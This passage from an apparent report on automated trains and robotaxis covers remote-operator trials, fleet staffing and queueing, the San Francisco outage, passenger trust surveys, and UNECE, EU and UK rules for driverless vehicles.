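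Remote drivers have now taken real trains on similar short trips. Semana reports that Deutsche Bahn and the manufacturer Alstom have begun testing a Munich S-Bahn train that sends high-definition video from front and side cameras over a 5G mobile network. The reported delay is below 0.05 seconds, less than any robotaxi company reported to the Senate inquiry. At Alstom's factory in Hennigsdorf near Berlin, visitors rode an S-Bahn train whose driver sat 20 kilometres away. According to Libertatea, the driver slowed the train, reversed its direction and set off again without problems. Backup drivers sat in the cab but did not have to intervene.

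Such demonstrations show that the connection and controls can work for slow movements on a prepared route. A single successful ride is almost no evidence of how often the connection fails, and neither report mentions a test with a person or object on the track. The companies see depots as the first use. One operator could move several trains there, one after another, without walking between them, and no passengers would be on board.

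RemODtrAIn, a project led by Siemens Mobility with €17 million in federal funding, plans to add obstacle detection to remote driving. Railway Technology describes three separate sets of tests. The project will equip an ICE 4 high-speed train with 5G so that an operator can drive it remotely inside a depot, test the mobile connection on a regional train in Saxony, and run the obstacle detector in daily service on the Berlin S-Bahn. The partners plan to test and validate the technology on vehicles in 2028, so there are no results yet.

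Combining a detector on the train with a remote operator makes sense because the detector can keep working when the connection drops, and the operator may notice something the detector misses. But the two check each other properly only if they don't depend on the same camera.

### How many operators does a fleet need?

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per agent, though not all the cars are on the road at once. The agents work a total of about 11,760 hours a week, or about one hour for every 340 miles the fleet drives. No one could drive that far in an hour in a city, so the agents cannot be driving the fleet remotely, as some critics suspect they are.

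The figures don't show how often the cars need help. At 400,000 trips a week, the agents have just under two minutes per trip, enough for several short requests. All seven companies in the Senate inquiry refused to disclose how often their remote staff assist. Waymo says the rate per mile has fallen and its software settles most questions before an agent answers.

Suppose each of a fleet's 60 vehicles sends such a request once every two hours, and a request takes an operator three minutes on average. The fleet then sends 30 requests an hour, or 90 minutes of work. This is too much for one operator, but two would have 120 minutes available, which seems like more than enough.

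But requests arrive irregularly. Three may come within a minute, then none for 15 minutes. If they arrive independently at random and handling times vary widely (following an exponential distribution), the Erlang C formula from telephone engineering gives the share that must wait. Let a be the average number of operators kept busy, here 1.5, and c the number on duty. The share is W/(S + W), where W is aᶜ/c! × c/(c − a) and S is the sum of aᵏ/k! for k from 0 to c − 1. For two operators, W is 4.5 and S is 2.5, so 4.5/7, or 64 percent, of requests wait. Multiplying this share by 3/(c − a) minutes gives the average wait over all requests.

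| Operators | Share of time busy | Requests that wait | Average wait, all requests | Average wait, those that wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 64% | 3 min 51 s | 6 min |
| 3 | 50% | 24% | 28 s | 2 min |
| 4 | 38% | 7% | 5 s | 1 min 12 s |

Adding a third operator cuts the average wait by almost 90%, but all three are then idle half the time. A company that tried to save money by keeping its operators busy would leave many vehicles waiting in traffic.

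Larger fleets can use their staff more efficiently, because random peaks in requests in one place coincide with quiet periods elsewhere. With 1,200 vehicles and 40 operators, each operator still serves 30 vehicles, as in the first row, but only about one request in 20 has to wait. This advantage depends on requests from different vehicles being independent of one another.

### When the traffic lights go out

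On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected about a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that they can go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the surge of requests created a backlog. Waymo told California's public utilities regulator that cars making these requests wait at the junction until an agent answers. It also said that 829 of its cars had been in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

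City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*). That is roughly two for every car that had been in the area. The backlog also affected the phone line for emergency services. Dispatchers called it 31 times, and emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. City agencies reported three events in which the cars directly affected the fire department's response.

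The made-up fleet would do no better in a power cut. Suppose each of its 60 vehicles needs help again ten minutes after its last answer. Three operators can handle 60 requests an hour, so each vehicle gets one answer an hour, drives for ten minutes and then stands still for about 50. To answer every request immediately, the company would need about 14 operators working at any moment, and more to cover random peaks. The larger fleet would have the same problem, because all its vehicles would need help at the same time.

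Answering requests in order may not clear the road. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. An operator who sees only one car's request at a time can't easily work out which cars those are.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the problems began. Waymo paused it later that day. It has since started giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue considerably, but it also means fewer people check whether a car has interpreted the junction correctly.

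A railway could run out of operators even sooner, because driving a train remotely takes longer than answering a question. The 9-kilometre journey in Cogan and Milius's first experiment takes 13.5 minutes at 40 km/h. If a fault stopped ten trains and two operators had to drive them all that far, each driving one train at a time, the last two trains would wait 54 minutes before they moved.

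## What do passengers base their trust on?

Passengers on an automated train that stopped would not know whether the cause was a person on the track or a dirty sensor. They seldom see what a vehicle has detected, so they decide whether to board by what they notice, such as how smoothly the vehicle drives, whether staff are present, who runs the service and what the news has reported about it.

### Which trains would Europeans choose?

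Borsci and colleagues surveyed 519 residents of 23 European countries online between May and September 2025. Respondents read a short description of each Grade of Automation and chose the one they would feel most comfortable travelling with. Of the respondents, 47 percent chose GoA3, 36 percent GoA2, 10 percent GoA1 and 7 percent GoA4.

Fifty-four percent chose GoA3 or GoA4, in which no staff member has the job of watching the track, although a GoA3 attendant can take over in an emergency. Either they want staff mainly for other reasons, or they didn't notice that no one has this job, since the descriptions leave out how a train without a driver would detect an obstacle.

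Seven percent of respondents named full automation as their first choice. Borsci and colleagues conclude that only 7 percent accept it, but someone who is most comfortable with GoA3 may still be willing to board a GoA4 train. When the same respondents were asked to choose between a human driver and a driverless train, 53 percent had no preference, 35 percent wanted the driver and 12 percent wanted the driverless train.

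*Autonomous rail transport* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes a German study of more than 1,500 people that distinguished tolerance from preference. The figures in the table are from DLR's *Support for and acceptance of GoA3+ in passenger rail transport*.

| Type of train | Would not mind an autonomous train | Would prefer one |
|---|---|---|
| Suburban | 53% | 22% |
| Regional | 44% | 19% |
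| Long-distance | 36% | 13% |

Many of these passengers worried about who would help them on the spot if something went wrong. This worry could explain why approval falls with distance, because a suburban train is rarely more than a few minutes from a station. People may also simply be used to driverless metros.

### How fear and staffing relate to willingness

Borsci and colleagues also looked for answers associated with willingness to use autonomous trains, and reported these associations as odds ratios. The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so an 80 percent chance means odds of 4. For each additional point of fear on a five-point scale, the odds of a higher intention to use the trains were 0.30 times as high. For someone with an 80 percent chance of intending to use them, one more point of fear would correspond to a drop in the odds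 from 4 to 1.2, and in the chance from 80 to about 55 percent.

Respondents' fear scores were based on statements including that unattended trains are dangerous and that one might start moving before they had sat down. Unsurprisingly, people who think a train is dangerous don't plan to use it. None of the statements was about people or objects on the track.

People who rated having staff aboard one point more important had 0.60 times the odds of supporting autonomous trains more strongly. For example, a 60 percent chance of stronger support would become 47 percent. This result compares people who care more about staff with people who care less, so it doesn't predict how many passengers a railway would lose by removing its attendants.

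People who rated alternatives to on-board staff as more important were more supportive, with an odds ratio of 1.44 per point. Borsci and colleagues take this as a reason to invest in remote assistance. But of the four questions behind the importance score, two were about screens, one was about robots and only one was about contacting a remote operator. For emergencies, respondents rated the importance of screens at 3.95 out of 5, on-board staff at 3.88, remote operators at 3.45 and robots at 2.77. The odds ratio may therefore reflect views on screens more than trust in a person in a control room.

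The sample makes the percentages uncertain. It consisted of 138 volunteers recruited through social media and 381 members of a paid panel, who received €1.50 each. The volunteers were less likely to intend to use the trains. Men made up 61 percent of the sample and were less likely than women to insist on a human driver, so a sample with equal numbers of men and women would probably have been more cautious. Nearly half the respondents lived in southern Europe.

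The odds ratios are even more uncertain. An algorithm searched for the combination of questions that best matched people's answers, and Borsci and colleagues then estimated the odds ratios from the same answers. This kind of search tends to pick up chance patterns, which is why they report no p-values. The confidence intervals have the same weakness. Also, 63 percent of respondents had never used any kind of autonomous vehicle, so most were predicting their reaction to something unfamiliar.

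### Where earlier rail studies disagree

Most earlier studies also found that passengers want staff. Borsci and colleagues cite French interviews by Lemonnier and colleagues, in which people associated unstaffed trains with being abandoned in an emergency. Participants in every session of Arzer and colleagues' Dutch focus groups ranked onboard staff among the best solutions. More than 60 percent of respondents in a Sydney survey wanted driverless trains to keep a driver's cab, even if it served no practical purpose.

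The preference for staff seems to depend on how the question is asked. *Passenger Acceptability of Teleoperation in Railways* (Cogan, Tandetzki and Milius, 2022) surveyed 186 people, most of them in Germany. Asked directly, 53 percent preferred GoA3 and 13 percent GoA4. But when respondents chose between complete packages for a two-hour journey, part of it under remote control, an interactive information system did better than a steward on board. One possible reason is that people ask for staff when they don't have to give up anything else, but not when they have to choose between features. However, ticket price had the least influence on their choices, and they unexpectedly preferred longer periods of remote driving to shorter ones, so they may not have thought the packages through.

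Lemonnier and colleagues' interviewees distrusted remote supervisors, but 68 percent of the respondents in Cogan, Tandetzki and Milius liked the idea of a remote operator as a fallback. These findings can both be true, because a remote operator is better than no help when a train breaks down but a poor substitute for an attendant when a passenger falls ill.

The disagreement about experience is harder to resolve. *A survey on the acceptance of unattended trains* (Morast, Voß and colleagues, 2023) found that previous experience with such trains affected acceptance. In the German survey of 186 people, the group with experience had three times as many strong supporters as the rest, but that group included people who had only heard of remotely operated vehicles. Borsci and colleagues found no effect of experience on support or intention.

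Their method may have hidden an effect of experience. If riding a driverless metro makes people less afraid, and therefore more willing to use driverless trains, an analysis that already accounts for fear would show little further effect of experience. On the other hand, Lemonnier, Adelé and Dionisio (2021) reviewed studies of automated vehicles and found that contact with a real vehicle, rather than a description or simulator, did not change people's attitudes or how useful they thought the vehicles were.

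The findings on age are also mixed. In their survey, Borsci and colleagues found the strongest intention to use the trains among people aged 56 to 65, but they report that Morast's team found the highest acceptance among those aged 25 to 39.

### Robotaxi riders and everyone else

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with riding in one than people who haven't. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, in which 71 percent said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in a driverless car. Among those who had ridden in one, 40 percent said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5 percent of those who had not.

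Riding may have made people comfortable, or comfortable people may have been more likely to ride. Pew's figures are compatible with riding having no effect on comfort. Very comfortable riders make up about 2 percent of all adults (40 percent of 5 percent), and very comfortable non-riders make up nearly 5 percent. If riding changed nobody's mind, about 30 percent of people who were already very comfortable took a ride, compared with about 3 percent of everyone else. That tenfold difference is plausible because few people ride in a car that frightens them.

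People who try new vehicles early are also not typical passengers. In a German trial of level 4 shuttles, 97 percent of participants gave curiosity about the technology as a reason for joining (Hauslbauer, 2026, *KI-basierter Regelbetrieb Autonomer On-Demand-Verkehre*).

In a Cox Automotive survey described in Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026), 83 percent of riders thought better of autonomous vehicles after a ride. About one in five respondents had ridden in a robotaxi, four times the share Pew found. Cox's respondents were probably more interested in the technology than most Americans, or counted other kinds of automated car. One in five American adults would be more than 50 million people, and at its early 2026 rate of 400,000 trips a week, Waymo would need about two and a half years to carry that many, even if every trip carried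 someone new. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (MyNewsLA, 2026) reports that even in Los Angeles County, where robotaxis operate, only 5 percent of 1,280 residents had recently used one.

The market research company J.D. Power (2024) found that confidence in riding was 76 percent among robotaxi riders, 34 percent among non-riders in cities with robotaxis and 20 percent in the general population without such experience. EVMagz gives the sample as 3,773 people, 773 of them from cities with robotaxis. Seeing the cars every day may build confidence without a ride, but residents of San Francisco or Phoenix may also have been keener on new technology to begin with.

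The difference is just as large when people choose between services. In J.D. Power's *Robotaxis vs. Rideshare Vehicles*, 77 percent of riders would choose a robotaxi over a car with a human driver at the same price. In Toronto, where Waymo has no driverless service yet, only 15 percent would do so and 71 percent would choose the human driver, according to HeadTopics' *Poll*. If Waymo were $5 cheaper, nearly 60 percent would still choose the human driver.

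### What can a rider learn from an uneventful ride?

Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's comparison. If a robotaxi had a hundred times that rate, the chance of an injury crash on a five-mile ride would still be about 0.2 percent. Out of 1,000 first-time riders, about 998 would arrive safely, and many would probably tell their friends how well it drove. After 100 rides each, about 83 percent of them would still not have been in an injury crash.

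A rider would need about 800,000 miles without an injury crash, or 160,000 five-mile rides, to show from personal experience that an automated car is no worse than a human driver, by the rule of three. A rider who decides after one good ride that the car is safer than a human may be right, but one ride is almost no evidence for it.

Riders can learn more about things that happen often. Someone who feared that the car would ignore pedestrians altogether can reasonably feel calmer after watching it give way to 50 of them. But the rider can't tell from one ride whether the detector misses one pedestrian in 100 or one in 10,000, and has seen the car drive only in that day's weather.

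If riders were learning how reliable the car is, those who experienced a sudden stop or a near miss should trust it less afterward, and riders should stay cautious about conditions they haven't experienced, such as snow. The available rider surveys mostly measure whether trust went up. In J.D. Power's 2023 study, 47 percent of riders gained trust during a ride, and ITS Digest reports that another 51 percent kept their already high trust, which leaves about 2 percent for everyone else. Such a one-sided result is to be expected if nearly every ride went smoothly, whether the car was as safe as a human driver or a hundred times more dangerous. Most riders who gained trust therefore probably did so because nothing went wrong.

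These riders also had to remember how much they had trusted the car before. A better study would ask the same people before and after a ride to estimate how many injury crashes the cars have per million miles, then compare their answers with the actual rate. It could do the same before and after a widely reported crash. A single crash, like a single safe ride, is weak evidence about the crash rate, but people may react far more strongly to the crash.

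YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened in 2026 while more of them considered using it. This suggests that a company's reputation and people's willingness to ride can move in opposite directions. However, a national trend can't be attributed to a particular crash, and considering a ride doesn't show that people trust the car's detector.

### Should passengers trust the detector or the people responsible for it?

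Trying to calibrate passengers' own trust may be worthwhile. A passenger mainly has to decide whether to board, not judge the detector from second to second as a supervising driver does. For that decision, comparing the overall risk with that of a taxi or their own car is enough. Someone who has read that Waymo's cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers has a better reason to trust them than someone who has taken 100 good rides. But this is trust in the whole car, not specifically in its perception, and it requires believing a figure that comes from the company.

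The other view is that passengers should rely on institutions, as they do when they board an aircraft without knowing how its instruments work. An assessor can examine thousands of encounters and a regulator can withdraw a permit, while a passenger can do neither. People already seem to consider who is responsible. In a survey of 1,003 people in Germany by Bitkom, the country's digital industry association, 74 percent said they would use a self-driving taxi and 57 percent a self-driving car. The two could use identical technology, but a company maintains the taxi and is responsible for it. Some respondents, however, may have been thinking about the cost of buying a car.

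Trust in institutions can be just as badly calibrated as trust in a detector. Texas lets companies certify for themselves that their vehicles meet state requirements, as FOX 7 Austin's *Poll* explains, but a passenger in Austin might assume that the state has tested the car's perception. Officials can also be misled, as they were after the Cruise crash.

People's opinions of automated vehicles also depend on much besides safety. A San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters found that 54 percent of moderates but only 25 percent of progressives considered self-driving cars a good thing, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. Both groups share the streets with the same cars, so the difference can hardly be due to how well the cars detect pedestrians. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless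 vehicles* (2026) reports that an analysis of 4,631 US adults linked people's willingness to ride with their fears about jobs and inequality.

It is unclear whether job fears matter as much for trains. Borsci and colleagues report that 58.7 percent of their respondents believed driverless trains would increase unemployment, but they also report an average answer of 2.48 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. If 58.7 percent had chosen 4 or 5, the average would have been at least 2.76, even if everyone else had chosen 1, so either one of the figures is wrong or the scale was reversed.

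The case for relying on institutions is stronger for perception, because passengers see so little of what the detector does. But passengers need some way to tell a careful institution from a careless one. In the Cox survey, 64 percent wanted autonomous vehicles to be "significantly safer" than human drivers. Waymo's figures arguably meet that demand already, so either few people know them or few accept them from the company that runs the cars. An independent body could publish crashes and mileage for every operator, alongside comparable figures for human drivers on the same streets. In the Texas poll, 80 to 83 percent favoured making companies report all collisions to the government, although the group that commissioned the poll campaigns for stricter rules.

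A driverless main-line service that doesn't exist yet has no crash record, but the railway could publish how often its detector missed test obstacles at the train's stopping distance, with separate figures for daylight, darkness and fog. It could also publish the conditions in which its trains slow down or stop running. Few passengers would read the figures, but journalists and passenger groups could check them.

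None of this would help a passenger who is worried about being alone in a stopped train or about the other people in the carriage. Nearly 40 percent of Berlin residents said they might feel unsafe because of other passengers in an automated shuttle with no driver, according to idw's *67 Prozent der Berliner\*innen würden autonome Busshuttles nutzen*. For passengers with these worries, the railway should publish how long the control room takes to answer an emergency call and how long staff take to reach a stopped train. Passengers can compare these times with their own experience, which they can't do with the miss rate.

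## What do road vehicle rules require?

The main road vehicle rules specify who must notice an obstacle and what the manufacturer must do to make that likely. They set no limit on the share of pedestrians a detector may miss. Three rules from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle regulations apply in Europe, Japan and many other countries, divide the task of noticing obstacles between person and car in different ways.

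| Who must notice the obstacle? | UN rule | If the person does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| The driver, all the time | Regulation 171, driver control assistance | The car warns the driver, then slows down and stops |
| The car, with a driver who takes over on request | Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | The car stops by itself |
| The car, in some versions with a person ready to take over | Regulation 185, automated driving systems | The car brings itself to a safe stop |

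### While the driver must watch

Regulation 171 covers level 2 systems, which steer, accelerate and brake while the driver remains responsible. It took effect on 22 September 2024, according to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). Because the driver is responsible for noticing pedestrians, many of the regulation's requirements concern the driver's attention.

The car has to detect when the driver has stopped taking part in the driving, by checking for hands off the wheel and eyes off the road. It first prompts the driver to hold the wheel or look up, then makes the warning more urgent, and finally signals that the driver must take control. If the driver does not respond, the car slows to a stop. The timing matters because, at 100 km/h, a car that lets its driver look away for five seconds travels 139 metres in that time. The experiments in which drivers saw the obstacle and still hit it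 cast doubt on whether such warnings make drivers ready to act.

The manufacturer must also declare the system's limits, such as road types or weather it cannot handle. When the car detects that it has reached one of these limits, it must alert the driver. This helps only if the car can detect the limit, which is the issue in the American inquiry into Tesla's crashes in glare and fog. Manufacturers must explain the system to drivers free of charge and may not mislead customers about what it can do.

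Amendments made in 2025 allow drivers to take their hands off the wheel on motorways if the car checks that their eyes are on the road. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that BMW was the first manufacturer in Germany to gain approval for such a system, in the iX3, which uses eye tracking to confirm lane changes. Hands-free driving makes supervision more comfortable, but it may also slow drivers' reactions, since drivers in Hussain and colleagues' study reacted faster to silent failures with their hands on the wheel.

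A draft supplement from March 2026 would revise the criteria for visual engagement and the rules on when a car may omit its request that the driver hold the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), a summary in a database of vehicle regulations. The summary also describes a related proposal that would commit regulators to reviewing the regulation continuously as data come in.

EU law lets a national authority grant a provisional exemption for functions that no rule covers yet. Other member states may accept the exemption before the European Commission decides for the whole Union. Tesla sought approval for its supervised system from the Dutch authority, RDW, relying on Regulation 171 for some functions and on this exemption for others. The driver must watch the road under both the regulation and the exemption.

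China has moved towards similar controls. In April 2025, after a fatal crash involving driver assistance, its industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what their systems can do. In September 2025, it published a draft mandatory standard for level 2 systems, which is planned to take effect in 2027. The draft includes both driver monitoring and tests of how the car itself handles obstacles.

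### When the car hands the driving back

Regulation 157 covers level 3 lane keeping on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. It took effect on 22 January 2021, according to a United Nations status list. At first it allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h.

While the system is on, the driver may stop watching. If the car approaches the end of the motorway or detects a problem it cannot handle, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. It must make the request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver has not responded after ten seconds, the car may begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which it switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, in most cases at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre at once.

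In those ten seconds, a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. The driver therefore cannot protect against an obstacle that appears suddenly, and the regulation requires the car itself to brake or steer. Like a request to a remote operator, a transition demand does not help when the car has failed to detect an obstacle.

Unlike most rules for automated driving, Regulation 157 sets numerical requirements for perception. A car with a top speed of 60 km/h in automated mode must detect objects at least 46 metres ahead. Stopping within that distance takes braking of about 3 m/s², which a car can easily achieve. The original text also required the car to avoid a pedestrian crossing in plain view at up to 5 km/h, even though pedestrians are not supposed to be on the roads where the system operates. A regulator can test both requirements on a track, but neither limits how often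 the system may miss an object, and a car that passes once in good light may still fail at dusk.

### What the driverless rules demand of a manufacturer

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first international rules for systems that do all the driving (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). In two separate votes, it adopted the same requirements under two agreements. Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, whose member countries recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but does not provide mutual recognition.

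The draft rules cover perception only briefly. The system must "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task, and its driving must not cause a collision. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the American law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, notes that the rules set no quantitative performance requirements and prescribe no particular sensors. The manufacturer must describe the operational design domain, including weather and lighting, and show that the car is safe within it.

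The rules impose a series of linked duties. The first is to have a safety management system, which is the company's own procedures for finding hazards, assigning responsibility for them and checking that somebody has dealt with them. Auditors examine these procedures from development until the vehicle leaves service. With such a system, someone at Uber might have had to consider what would happen if a single operator stopped watching the road.

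The manufacturer then has to collect evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. It must also show that its test environments are credible, because a detector may do better on simulated images than on real ones. An amendment proposed two weeks before the vote would require manufacturers to document what each simulation tool covers and its limits, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

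All this goes into the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. An approval authority or another assessor reviews the safety case, which must hold for the software the car is running. A UN working text on AI, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained network as a new version that needs fresh validation, so a manufacturer cannot let a detector keep learning in customers' cars.

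After sale, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events and report them. Under draft guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, reportable failures include repeated departures from the performance requirements, and a single case can be enough if it reveals an unreasonable risk. This monitoring and reporting should uncover weaknesses that no test anticipated, but misses that ended harmlessly will be found only if the manufacturer looks for them.

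Finally, the car must store data about safety-relevant events. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a May 2026 proposal that would require the car to keep camera images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. The video that Cruise's remote staff saw was also 14 seconds long, and it ended too early to show the car dragging the pedestrian. Images from before the impact would show whether the pedestrian was visible, but investigators may need a longer recording to see what the car did next.

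### How good is a competent driver?

The safety case must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This standard is stricter than the average-driver benchmark in the robotaxi crash comparisons, but there is no official measurement of how well a competent driver spots a pedestrian at night.

In May 2026, the United Kingdom proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they have applied the standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a manufacturer may compare its system with a model of a reference driver or start from the behaviour expected on the road.

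The result can depend on which reference driver is chosen. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A reference driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² stops after about 24 metres. One who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 35 metres and hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. An automated car that detects the pedestrian late and hits them at 20 km/h does better than the second driver but worse than the first. Regulation 157 reduces this uncertainty by including a driver model with fixed reaction times, but only for certain motorway situations.

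### When do the rules take effect?

Press reports differ on when the rules will enter into force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the date about a month away, while *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the European car suppliers' association CLEPA, gave late 2026 or early 2027. A UNECE official told AFP that he expected January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

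The treaty documents support January. On 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) formally notified the parties to the 1958 agreement of draft Regulation 185. The regulation will take effect six months later, on about 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties object before then. Blocking it would take objections from 13 of the 62 parties, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote. Regulation 171 followed the same timetable, taking effect exactly six months after the United Nations (2024) sent out its draft on 22 March 2024.

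The one-month forecast may have referred to the notification, which came 36 days after the vote. The Global Technical Regulation needs no such waiting period at UN level because the vote establishes it. But the regulation has no effect on a manufacturer until a country puts it into national law.

### Fallback users and remote staff

The rules for driverless cars also cover cars that still need a person. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an overview by a vehicle security company, distinguishes features that need a fallback user, who takes over on request, from features that don't. Before handing over, the car must check that the fallback user is ready. If the user doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a safe state, usually a complete stop. Proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs says this may happen in the car's lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space. Stopping in a fast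 lane is allowed but can create a new danger, so the manufacturer must justify when the car would do so.

The rules give remote staff much less attention. Regulation 185 refers to remote activities 19 times but defines only one such activity, remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. The drafting group could not agree on definitions of "remote intervention" and "remote interaction". Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* gives both terms the same meaning, help with a driving decision while the car keeps driving itself. This matches the remote assistance that robotaxi companies use.

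Without clear definitions, it is hard to say how good remote staff must be. A manufacturer would have to describe their role in its safety case and, under the guidance on reporting, report departures from that description. The agent in Michigan who gave the wrong answer about the school bus may have followed every procedure. If so, the safety case was flawed, because it presumably relied on the agent being able to answer correctly, but the error might not count as a departure from the safety case. UNECE's drafting group has asked for three more years to work on the rules, and GlobalAutoRegs lists further tasks for that period.

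### Approval before sale or recall afterwards

In the EU, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards. Sidley notes that there is no federal standard for automated driving. States may also require permits, as California does.

The US federal regulator, NHTSA, acts mostly after something has gone wrong. It requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, and it can investigate defects and order a recall. A software recall usually means an update, so the cars do not have to go back to a workshop.

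Waymo's recall over school buses shows how this works. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around a stopped bus that was letting children off. Waymo said the car had come out of a driveway partly blocked by the bus and could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. By 20 November, the Austin school district had counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, at least five of them after the company had changed its software. In December, Waymo filed a recall of about 3,000 cars.

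The count of 19 came from cameras on the buses, so it did not depend on what the cars had detected, but calculating a miss rate would also require the number of stopped buses the cars had encountered. The recall shows the weakness of correcting faults afterwards, because children were getting on and off buses while Waymo and NHTSA were learning about the problem. The recall also did not prevent the remote agent's wrong answer in Austin a month later, because updating the driving software does not correct a remote agent's errors.

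Recalls do have an advantage over approval, because they respond to what vehicles do on real roads. The UN rules are meant to keep this advantage through monitoring and reporting. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that parties to the 1998 agreement are expected to start their national process for adopting a new regulation, or notify the UN if they conclude that they cannot. Sidley, however, considers it very unlikely that the United States will adopt the UN rules. One obstacle is that federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, while a safety case leaves the assessor to judge whether the argument is good enough.

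Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts more emphasis on who is responsible. Before a vehicle may drive itself, a company called the authorised self-driving entity must take responsibility for how it drives. The government must set safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. If the car needs a person who can take over, that person is called the user-in-charge and is generally not liable for how the car drives itself. If it needs nobody on board, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and respond to problems. Giving the authorities false or misleading safety information can be a crime, so a company that kept quiet about its car dragging a pedestrian, as Cruise did, could face prosecution. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

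China helped write the UN rules. Its representative told UNECE in January 2026 that China's national regulation builds on the Global Technical Regulation but adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The 1998 agreement allows governments to set stricter rules than the international ones.

### Does the EU AI Act require human oversight of a car?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, stop it, and remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. The article does not apply directly to a pedestrian detector that can trigger the brakes, even though such a detector may well legally count as high-risk.

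The reason is in Article 2 of the Act, which treats products differently depending on the law that already governs their safety. Section B of Annex I lists laws with their own approval systems, including those on motor vehicles and on the interoperability of railways. Only a few provisions of the Act apply to high-risk AI in products covered by these laws, and Article 14 is not one of them. Lawmakers did not want manufacturers to go through two separate approvals for the same product.

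The Act can still affect vehicles indirectly, because the Commission must consider the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, when it writes new technical rules under the vehicle and rail laws. The Commission could, for instance, require a display that shows a supervisor when the detector is unreliable. Until then, rules such as Regulation 171 determine what a driver must be able to see and do.

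The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, does not appear to change this. The Commission's November 2025 proposal postponed the duties for high-risk systems and left vehicles and railways in Section B. Products in that section do not have to meet those duties directly, so a later deadline makes little difference to them.

### A pedestrian at dusk

The law leaves much for the manufacturer to argue, so engineers use voluntary standards to structure that argument. Three of these standards address different parts of the same problem, as the example of a single hazard shows.

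Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 50 km/h on a wet street at dusk when its detector first finds a pedestrian in a dark coat 25 metres ahead. The car takes half a second to respond and brakes at 4 m/s². It needs about 31 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 25 km/h. On a dry road, it could brake at 7 m/s² and stop in about 21 metres.

ISO 26262, the older standard for faulty electronics, does not cover this crash because nothing in the car is broken. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when everything works as designed. Engineers look for triggering conditions, here the combination of dusk, dark clothing and a wet road, and then change the system or restrict its use. If the car slowed to 40 km/h in these conditions, it could stop in time, within about 21 metres. Engineers could also add an infrared camera. The standard also requires them to search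 for combinations they have not thought of, which is much harder because they cannot prove that any list of them is complete.

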